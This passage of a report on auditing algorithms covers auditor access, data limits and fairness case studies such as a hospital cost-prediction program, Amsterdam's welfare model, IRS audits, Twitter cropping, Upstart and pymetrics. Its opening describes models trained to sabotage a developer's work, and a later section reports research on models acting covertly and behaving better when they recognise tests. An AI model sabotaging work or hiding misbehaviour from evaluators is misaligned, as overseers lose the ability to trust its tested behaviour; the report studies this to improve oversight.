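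Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but the overall averages obscured them.

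The researcher didn't need the models' internals for this audit. Some knowledge of the company probably helped, because the sabotage appeared mainly in tasks that resembled Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would be hard to tell apart from harmless models without data resembling that work. Outsiders might therefore struggle to repeat the audit even with good black-box tools.

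### Planted faults, time and skill

Researchers planted the faults in all of these games, and planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief extra training can leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. If so, the games may make white-box tools look better than they are. CHIVE, a 2026 project by fellows at Anthropic, used behaviours that nobody had planted. It asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

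The effect of access is also hard to separate from the effects of time and skill. When the auditors in the UK game gained the ability to fine-tune, they also gained 80 hours and the experience of the first phase. Outside evaluators often get little access or time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators might not be able to make much use of white-box access even if they had it.

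The evidence so far suggests that training data and knowledge of how a system is used seem to help auditors of language models find faults more reliably than access to the system's internals does. Interpretability tools sometimes help, but well-designed queries have matched or beaten them in several direct comparisons. These games barely test the largely separate argument that deeper access helps auditors explain and repair faults.

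### When the data are incomplete or artificial

Data from the developer can also mislead auditors. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits for racial disparities in two models. One model predicted whether people released from prison in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted whether low-income people in New York had public health insurance. The researchers had the full data, so they could compare each restricted audit with a complete one.

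They considered three levels of access. In the first, the auditor gets only counts for each group, such as how many people the model wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. In the second, the auditor gets individual records and either the model's predictions or the ability to query the model. In the third, the auditor gets individual records without predictions, and has to train a copy of the model and audit the copy.

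Counts alone were good enough to measure a disparity, even after the researchers added random noise to protect people's privacy. They used differential privacy, in which a smaller ε means stronger protection. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about three people when ε is 0.5 and about 28 when ε is 0.05. Audits of 1,000 people needed an ε of about 0.5 to be reliable, while 0.05 was enough for audits of more than 5,000. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also used only counts when it examined the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

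However, counts can't show why a disparity exists. Individual records are more useful for that, but more can go wrong with them. The simplest problem is a small sample. When the true gap was seven percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group as the one the model disadvantaged.

Missing inputs can hide a disparity altogether. Suppose the hiring program's developer removes career breaks from the records it gives an auditor, who then runs them through the program. The program can't penalise breaks that aren't in the records, so women's scores move closer to men's. In the simulations, large disparities also shrank towards zero as the researchers removed inputs. An auditor can avoid this problem if the developer also hands over the program's original decisions, because those still reflect the missing inputs.

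Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, did worst. The programs that generate them learn the broad patterns in the real data and tend to lose unusual cases, which more often come from minorities. They can also lose the link between group and outcome that the auditor wants to measure. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Data from one suggested parity whether or not it existed, and data from the other three understated every disparity.

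The results for large disparities need some caution. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers created large ones by reassigning people to racial groups according to the model's predictions. Groups defined this way tend to look more alike whenever the predictions change, which probably exaggerates the effect of missing inputs. The finding about synthetic data is more robust because it also held for the original groups.

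Incomplete data can also create a false disparity. When the true disparity was close to zero and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the simulated audits overstated it. In a plain-language summary in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) argue that people should take a disparity seriously even if the auditor's data were imperfect. That seems right in most cases, but an auditor should first check whether one group's records have more missing values than the other's.

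### Developers' objections and secure access

Some developers dispute that auditors need deep access. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench now lends the claim some support for detecting hidden behaviour, but not for tracing a fault to a dataset or a design decision.

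Developers also worry about leaks. Auditors who could copy a model's weights could pass them on. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Some tests need a version of the model without its usual refusals, which a malicious auditor could misuse. Companies also have to find staff to set up safeguards and answer auditors' questions.

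Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of every file an auditor opens. A single contact person can reduce the burden on staff. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

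Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors full white-box access in a secure room at the developer's offices. The auditors would use the developer's machines, so the weights would never leave the company. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The main drawback is that auditors have to travel to the site.

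Remote access is more convenient but harder to design. A developer could build an interface that lets auditors run almost any white-box test without being able to copy the weights. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer's servers then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Some results could still reveal too much, such as the products of weights and internal activity, which auditors might be able to use to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides whether to allow it.

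Zaccour and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for personal data, in which auditors analyse complete, real records in a secure environment without taking copies away. This protects privacy without the distortions of synthetic data. Developers could also use secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden during a computation. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient for very large models, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

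Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries and basic information may be enough to audit a minor update to an existing model, while a large jump in capability calls for some access to the model's internals and much more documentation. They would use full white-box access mainly for models far more capable than their predecessors, or when the decision to release a model depends on the audit's result.

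## Why does testing a fix usually need the developer?

Suppose an auditor has shown that the hiring program from the earlier example favours men. To correct it, someone has to find the cause, build an altered version, and measure how much that version favours men and how useful it is. Then the developer has to deploy it, and someone has to check how it treats real applicants. Outsiders can do parts of this alone, but they rarely have what they need to rebuild the system, and they can't install a new version in the developer's product.

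### From a finding to a working fix

An outsider could suspect that the hiring program's fault lay in its target label, managers' ratings of current staff, but could hardly confirm it. The developer could train the program on a different label, such as how much work each employee completed per month actually worked, because it has the staff records and training code this requires. It would then compare the old and new versions on people whose records it had not used in training. The aim is to find a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The comparison therefore has to measure how well each version serves that purpose as well as the gap between men and women, because choosing applicants by lottery would remove the gap but be useless for hiring.

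| Step | What an outsider can often do alone | What usually needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Suggest causes from the outputs | Confirm them from training data, documents and staff |
| Build an altered version | Retrain an open model, or build an imitation of a closed one | Retrain the actual system |
| Measure disparity and usefulness | Test the open model or the imitation, given suitable data | Test the actual system against real outcomes |
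| Deploy | Persuade customers to stop using the system | Change the product |
| Check in use | Repeat the audit on the system's outputs | Supply outcome records and say what changed |

Outsiders can do the most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can then retrain the model and compare versions. The AuditBench researchers did this when they trained hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, and outsiders could test a repair in the same way. But the developer may still keep the training data private, and the fault may have begun there. A repaired copy also doesn't replace the copies that other people already run.

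Outsiders can check a deployed fix with a re-audit, which repeats an earlier audit to see whether the system has improved, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose the hiring program shortlisted 10% of men and 8% of women before the fix, and shortlists 10% and 9% afterwards. The auditor has to detect a change of only one percentage point, and has to estimate four rates instead of two. Using the variances of all four rates in the earlier sample-size formula, each audit needs about 26,000 profiles per group, compared with 3,200 to detect the original gap. The auditor could use fewer profiles by resubmitting the same applications, provided the developer didn't recognise them. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show what the developer had changed.

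### A hospital program that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) went through most of these steps in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial program that scores patients to help American hospitals decide who should get extra care. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study used the scores for a scheme that gives patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

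The researchers had unusually good access. They had the program's inputs, scores and target label, and could link these to medical records and insurance claims showing what later happened to each patient. Their data came from the hospital, a customer of the manufacturer. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. The study was therefore external to the manufacturer, but it relied on access that the public lacks.

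The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without this gap by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it. In the simulation, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

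The program did not use race as an input. The disparity came from the target label, a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

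The program predicted spending accurately. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether it predicted cost accurately would have passed it. The researchers needed to measure illness as well to see the problem, and they needed medical records to do that.

### Trying other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data that differed only in their label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much of each outcome the patients in each model's top 3% accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

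| Target label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether the model in the last row is a less discriminatory alternative depends on what the hospital wants. If the aim is to find the most expensive patients, it's worse than the cost model, because its top group accounts for about a quarter less of total costs. If the aim is to prevent emergencies, it does almost as well as the cost model and selects nearly twice the share of Black patients. The model trained on avoidable costs does better than the cost model at preventing emergencies and also selects a larger share of Black patients.

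The hospital's doctors could already decide whom to enrol, but this human check corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have produced 26.9%.

The researchers did all of this without the manufacturer, but they needed a hospital. People with access to neither can still test parts of the method. Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from publishing patients' records, so they released their code with a synthetic dataset. This dataset is useful for checking the method, but the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues give some reason to be wary of measuring a disparity on synthetic data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit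 and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels on publicly available data, starting with a sample of only 1,024. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisited the hospital problem to examine how the choice of inputs matters. Researchers can find a promising fix this way, but someone still has to test it on the commercial product.

### The experiment with the manufacturer

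When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then began testing solutions together. They kept the program's sample, inputs and training process and changed only the label, replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. It fell because the new version gave higher scores to Black patients who were already ill, not because anyone's health improved.

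This experiment needed the manufacturer, which held the program's training process and the national data. Because the researchers changed only the label, they could attribute the improvement to that change with some confidence. An outsider who saw the disparity shrink between two releases couldn't identify the cause this way, because the manufacturer might have changed many things at once. The experiment also covered a far larger population than one hospital's patients.

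There is less evidence on the new index's usefulness, because the main article doesn't report how well it predicted cost or illness in the national data. Results from the three hospital models suggest the loss would be acceptable for many purposes, but those models used different labels and a much smaller sample.

### What happened to the new label

The article describes deployment only as a goal. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development.

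The researchers didn't name the manufacturer, but journalists did. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that the program was Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum, and that Optum was working with the researchers on a remedy. On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue, New York regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model predicted cost very well, as intended. The newspaper reported no commitment to change the product.

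More than four years later, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied "remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He didn't name them, so his testimony doesn't show whether Impact Pro still predicted cost.

None of these accounts reports that Optum deployed the new label, how many hospitals received it, or what the disparity was afterwards. The 84% reduction is therefore a test result, and its effect on patients is unknown. Optum may have changed the product without announcing it, and an outsider would have had trouble telling.

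Customers did get some help checking their own systems. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* describes an initiative, founded in November 2019, that worked with health-care systems to list the algorithms they used and look for badly chosen labels. In its guide for such reviews, as summarised by Medical Device Network, the initiative tells organisations to adjust a biased algorithm or scrap it if they can't fix the bias. A hospital can scrap a purchased program on its own but may need the supplier to adjust it.

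Obermeyer argued in his testimony that buyers and regulators could hold a program to a standard without looking inside it. They could require the developer to state exactly what the program predicts, then test its predictions on independent data and refuse to pay if it fails. He thought this would also protect trade secrets. The proposal would have caught the problem he studied, since a developer could no longer sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of need.

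Obermeyer acknowledged that getting independent data is hard. He pointed to a free testing service from Dandelion Health, a company he co-founded, but developers have to upload their algorithms to use it. His proposal gives buyers a way to pressure developers, who would still have to produce the fix.

### A fix that failed in use

Amsterdam's welfare department controlled its own system but still couldn't make its fix work. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that decision. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag can harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

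Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 inputs. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postal codes, that might stand in for them.

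City officials chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This is the product of two other quantities:

$$\frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{all applicants}} = \frac{\text{flagged}}{\text{all applicants}} \times \frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{flagged}}$$

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.3% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of the group. It flagged 34.6% of Dutch applicants, and 39.6% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.7%. The city compared the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, even though a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant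 was Dutch. As long as the model flags one group more often than the other, it can't equalise both measures.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' record and found the opposite tendencies, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

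To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, making some examples count more than others when fitting the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not. On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

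The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than the old process, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better at picking applications that deserved investigation.

### Why the pilot gave a different answer

Part of the explanation is that more than half of the training examples had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people, which Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed by raising the cut-off score. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

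Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of applicants overall, as it did in the earlier test, an auditor would need roughly 2,300 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference. The whole pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications. The auditor would need fewer per group if wrong flags were more common, which they may well have been. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer, and the project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement. But the city could not assure people in the meantime that the model wasn't discriminating against them.

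In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The whole project ended in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, so abandoning the faulty system left a known disparity in place. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that disparity.

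The early test exposed a large bias before the model affected anyone, but it couldn't show how the corrected version would behave with new applicants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, from April 2026, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Her claim fits the pilot but seems too strong for Amsterdam's first test.

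The case also shows what outsiders can add when a developer helps them. European data-protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists received results for eight demographic groupings at three stages of the project, before and after reweighting. They found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and that the correction had widened the gap. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

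Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this arrangement required trusting the city, which could have supplied false totals. The journalists saw no sign that it had, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Someone relying on the city's public description would have learned much less. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but doesn't mention the pilot's results.

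### When the model can recognise the test

Smart Check couldn't tell a test from a real application, but some language models can detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether a fix has worked. In a project reported by Schoen and colleagues in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding their actions from the people they were working for. The trained models acted covertly much less often in tests, but they sometimes detected that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may occur only when they detect a test.

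An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, the measured rate is

$$0.75 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 2\% = 8\%$$

Now suppose that training only makes the model better at recognising tests, so that it spots three quarters of them. The measured rate of covert action falls to 4%, although the model behaves exactly as before both when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. In real work that doesn't resemble a test, it would still act covertly 10% of the time.

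Training may also have made the models more honest in general, and the two effects can occur together. To separate them, researchers could estimate how often a model recognises each test and compare its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't. They could also build tests from realistic tasks, or look for covert actions in records of actual use. Outsiders can attempt some of this through a public interface, but they couldn't have retrained OpenAI's closed models, and they would need the company's permission to examine its usage records.

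## Which other insider reviews changed a system, and which did not?

In the hospital case, the published accounts don't show that the tested fix reached patients. Four other reviews examined American tax audits, Twitter's photo cropping, an online lender and the hiring company pymetrics. Twitter removed the cropping feature, the tax authority and the lender changed some of their practices, and pymetrics passed its audit with no reported correction. None of these reviews measured the disparity again after a change.

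### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to examine. Below, "tax audit" means an IRS examination of a taxpayer, and "algorithmic audit" means the study of the software. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) had already found that the IRS was auditing the people with the lowest incomes at the same rate as those with the highest, even though underreporting became more common as income rose.

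In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for racial disparities in IRS audits. Most of the team worked at universities, but one member worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury Department. They had data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014, and the IRS told some of them how it selected returns. IRS policy limited what they could publish about that process, and the Treasury checked their results for confidential information.

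They also had data on nearly 72,000 people whom the IRS had picked at random. The IRS finds out how much someone has underreported only by auditing them, so ordinary tax audits reveal little about the returns its software passes over. The random sample let the researchers test other ways of selecting returns.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood, then calculated a range that should contain the true disparity if certain assumptions hold. They checked those assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. The tax-audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, a large gap given an overall rate of 0.54%. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

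Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face a tax audit as other claimants. This gap remained among claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, so larger underreporting didn't explain it.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection programs. Those designed to detect wrongly claimed credits, like the main IRS program for these claimants, selected Black claimants more often than others, while those designed to find the largest total of underreported tax selected them less often.

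The two aims select different people. The claimants who underreport most tend to have business income and hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately non-Black, and much of what they owe is tax on the hidden income, which is ignored in a program focused on credits. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, which directly affects the size of the credit. As in the hospital program, the disparity came largely from what the software was designed to predict.

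If the IRS changed the aim and audited the same number of claimants, it would detect more underreported tax, but each tax audit would cost more because more of them would deal with business income. The IRS does about 70% of its tax audits by mail, which is cheap for the agency but can be hard on poor households. It often withholds the refund until the audit is over, and it generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time.

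Elzayn and the other researchers released the first version of their paper in January 2023. Congressional leaders called for closer scrutiny of race in tax enforcement (Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar, 2024). In May the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the finding. In September Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming certain credits, including this one, and change how it selected their returns.

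The study can't show whether this worked, because its data end with tax year 2018. Fewer mail audits of these claimants would probably narrow the overall gap, since so much of it arose among them. But if the IRS did fewer of these audits without changing how it selected them, Black claimants would still be several times as likely as other claimants to be audited by mail.

### Twitter removes its cropping software

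In September 2020, people complained that Twitter's photo cropping favoured lighter-skinned people. Some users also said that it focused on women's bodies. Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested both complaints by running the company's model directly on thousands of combinations of photos, as they describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021).

The model predicted how strongly each point in a photo would attract people's gaze, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. The researchers collected photos of celebrities and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they put a random photo from one beside a random photo from the other and recorded which person the model chose. They repeated this 10,000 times. An unbiased model would have chosen each group about half the time. This one favoured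 women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

A Twitter user had already tried a similar test with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the software had chosen Black faces more often. Chance alone could easily move a result based on 92 pairs ten percentage points away from 50%, but would rarely move one based on 10,000 pairs by more than one point. The employees' result was therefore much more precise, but it described only the celebrities in their collection, of whom 213 were white women.

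The employees could also see the model's scores, which helped them look for causes. When a photo showed several people, their scores often differed only slightly, but the software always cropped to the person with the highest score, so small differences in scores became large differences in who appeared. When the researchers scored each photo separately before comparing them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in the collection, but called this speculative.

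The researchers found little support for the complaint that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. They tested 100 photos of men and 100 of women in which the body was likely to be visible, and the software cropped to something other than the head in at most three photos of each sex. In those cases, it had usually picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues discussed fixes such as letting users choose among several high-scoring crop points, but they recommended removing automatic cropping, partly because even a model that chose each group equally often would deny people control over how they appeared. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard shapes uncropped in its phone apps, with a preview of how each would look. Anyone could verify this change by posting a photo.

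How much the study contributed is less clear. Twitter had already promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, so the complaints may have been enough to prompt the change. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed most of the machine-learning ethics team behind the study. The removal needed little upkeep, whereas a corrected model would have needed people to keep testing it. But the dismissals left Twitter with fewer people to examine its other algorithms.

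### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart runs a lending platform whose models predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, using some unusual data, including where an applicant studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that otherwise similar applicants were charged more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. In December 2020 Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the lending model. The firm had access to the model and its data but could only recommend changes.

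The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes some changes Upstart made before any testing. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the test scores of their incoming students and began grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group counted the same, on average, as other colleges.

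The monitor then checked whether any single input served mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It found no good evidence of this, although its method couldn't rule out that a combination of inputs did so. It also found that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate. It used a stricter version of the four-fifths rule, in which a group's approval rate should be at least 90% of the comparison group's. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported the company's reply that the whole industry had this problem, partly because of racial inequities in credit scores.

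Relman Colfax, the monitor, searched for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model by adjusting the model's settings and trying different combinations of inputs. A candidate could not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model, create a new disparity for another group, or significantly worsen an existing disparity. The firm found a model that it thought would probably have been viable. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead of asking the company to adopt that alternative.

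Upstart accepted most of the procedure but rejected the monitor's test of whether an alternative was accurate enough. Under that test, a fairer model passed if its accuracy fell within the range estimated as likely for the existing model. To take invented numbers, if the existing model scores 80.0 on some measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.5, the range is about 79 to 81, and a fairer model that scores 79.5 would pass.

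Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference. Models tested on the same applicants tend to do well or badly together, so this uncertainty can be much smaller. If both standard errors are 0.5 and the correlation between the two scores is 0.98, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.1$$

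The fairer model's shortfall would be 0.5, give or take about 0.2. It would be statistically significant, and the fairer model would fail.

Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, but Relman Colfax, the monitor, was asking whether the difference would matter in practice. A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Some lenders already tolerate a fixed loss of accuracy in a fairer model, often the same loss they would accept before rebuilding an ageing model. The monitor's alternative predicted default about as well as the existing model, but its estimated effects on the business were mixed. Upstart argued that a loss of accuracy would hurt it more than a bank, because it depended on lenders and investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy.

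The monitor's rule also has a weakness. If the uncertainty comes from limited test data, a company that tests on fewer applicants gets a wider range and may accept a larger loss of accuracy. The firm conceded that a court might prefer a stricter standard, but warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy may rarely adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its search. Developers optimise the existing model for the same measure they use to judge alternatives, so an alternative will often score slightly worse.

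The two sides never settled this. Upstart said it offered a less discriminatory alternative of its own that could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate this claim. Upstart also proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two campaigning organisations declined to endorse it.

Upstart did change its testing. It began checking for stand-ins with a method based on the monitor's, adopted the 90% threshold and improved its search for alternatives. It also developed a new search technique, but planned to use it mainly for gaps that fell below the 80% mark. The evidence comes from the monitor's report, which relies on Upstart's word for some of these changes. The report doesn't show that Upstart adopted a fairer model or that the approval gap narrowed.

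### pymetrics passes its audit

pymetrics has job applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as attitude to risk and processing speed. For each job, it trains a model to find applicants who play like the employer's high-performing staff. In 2020 the company hired Wilson and colleagues to check its claim that every model complied with the four-fifths rule before employers used it.

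The auditors received the code from seven completed client projects, with full data for one of them, and watched an employee build and deploy a model. They had five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying manipulated data?
- Did the company have safeguards against careless or malicious staff?
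- Did its handling of missing data distort the results?

The first two checks found no problem. For the third, the auditors supplied manipulated data, including data that over-represented white men, but couldn't get a biased model past the tests. For the fourth, they found that an employee could in principle upload an untested model. But the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

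For the fifth question, the auditors examined how pymetrics filled gaps in players' data. It used the median value for all players, which affected Black players more because they tended to have more gaps. The auditors tried six other methods and found that the choice made no substantial difference to whether the models met the four-fifths rule.

### Safeguards and shared authorship

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. The auditors say they received all of it before they delivered their findings. The company could review a publication for 30 days and have proprietary information removed, but it could not otherwise edit the text or block publication. If the findings were negative, it could begin repairs during those 30 days and have them described in the publication. The auditors also kept their planned tests secret from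 the company. Wilson published the contract and budget on his *Algorithm Audits* web page, together with an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

The auditors alone wrote one account of the audit, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and removed a section on model training at the company's request. The other, an academic paper, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

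The two accounts differ slightly on the missing data. In their own report, Wilson and colleagues suggest that a different way of filling the gaps "may be the best choice", because it gave similar fairness and identified slightly more suitable candidates, though they caution that this might not hold for other data. The joint paper says they could not find a model that outperformed the original on fairness or predictive performance. The joint paper's version favours the company, but nothing indicates that the company caused the difference.

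Neither account reports any correction. Since the contract allowed pymetrics to have repairs described, their absence suggests that the audit didn't lead to any.

### What the pymetrics audit left out

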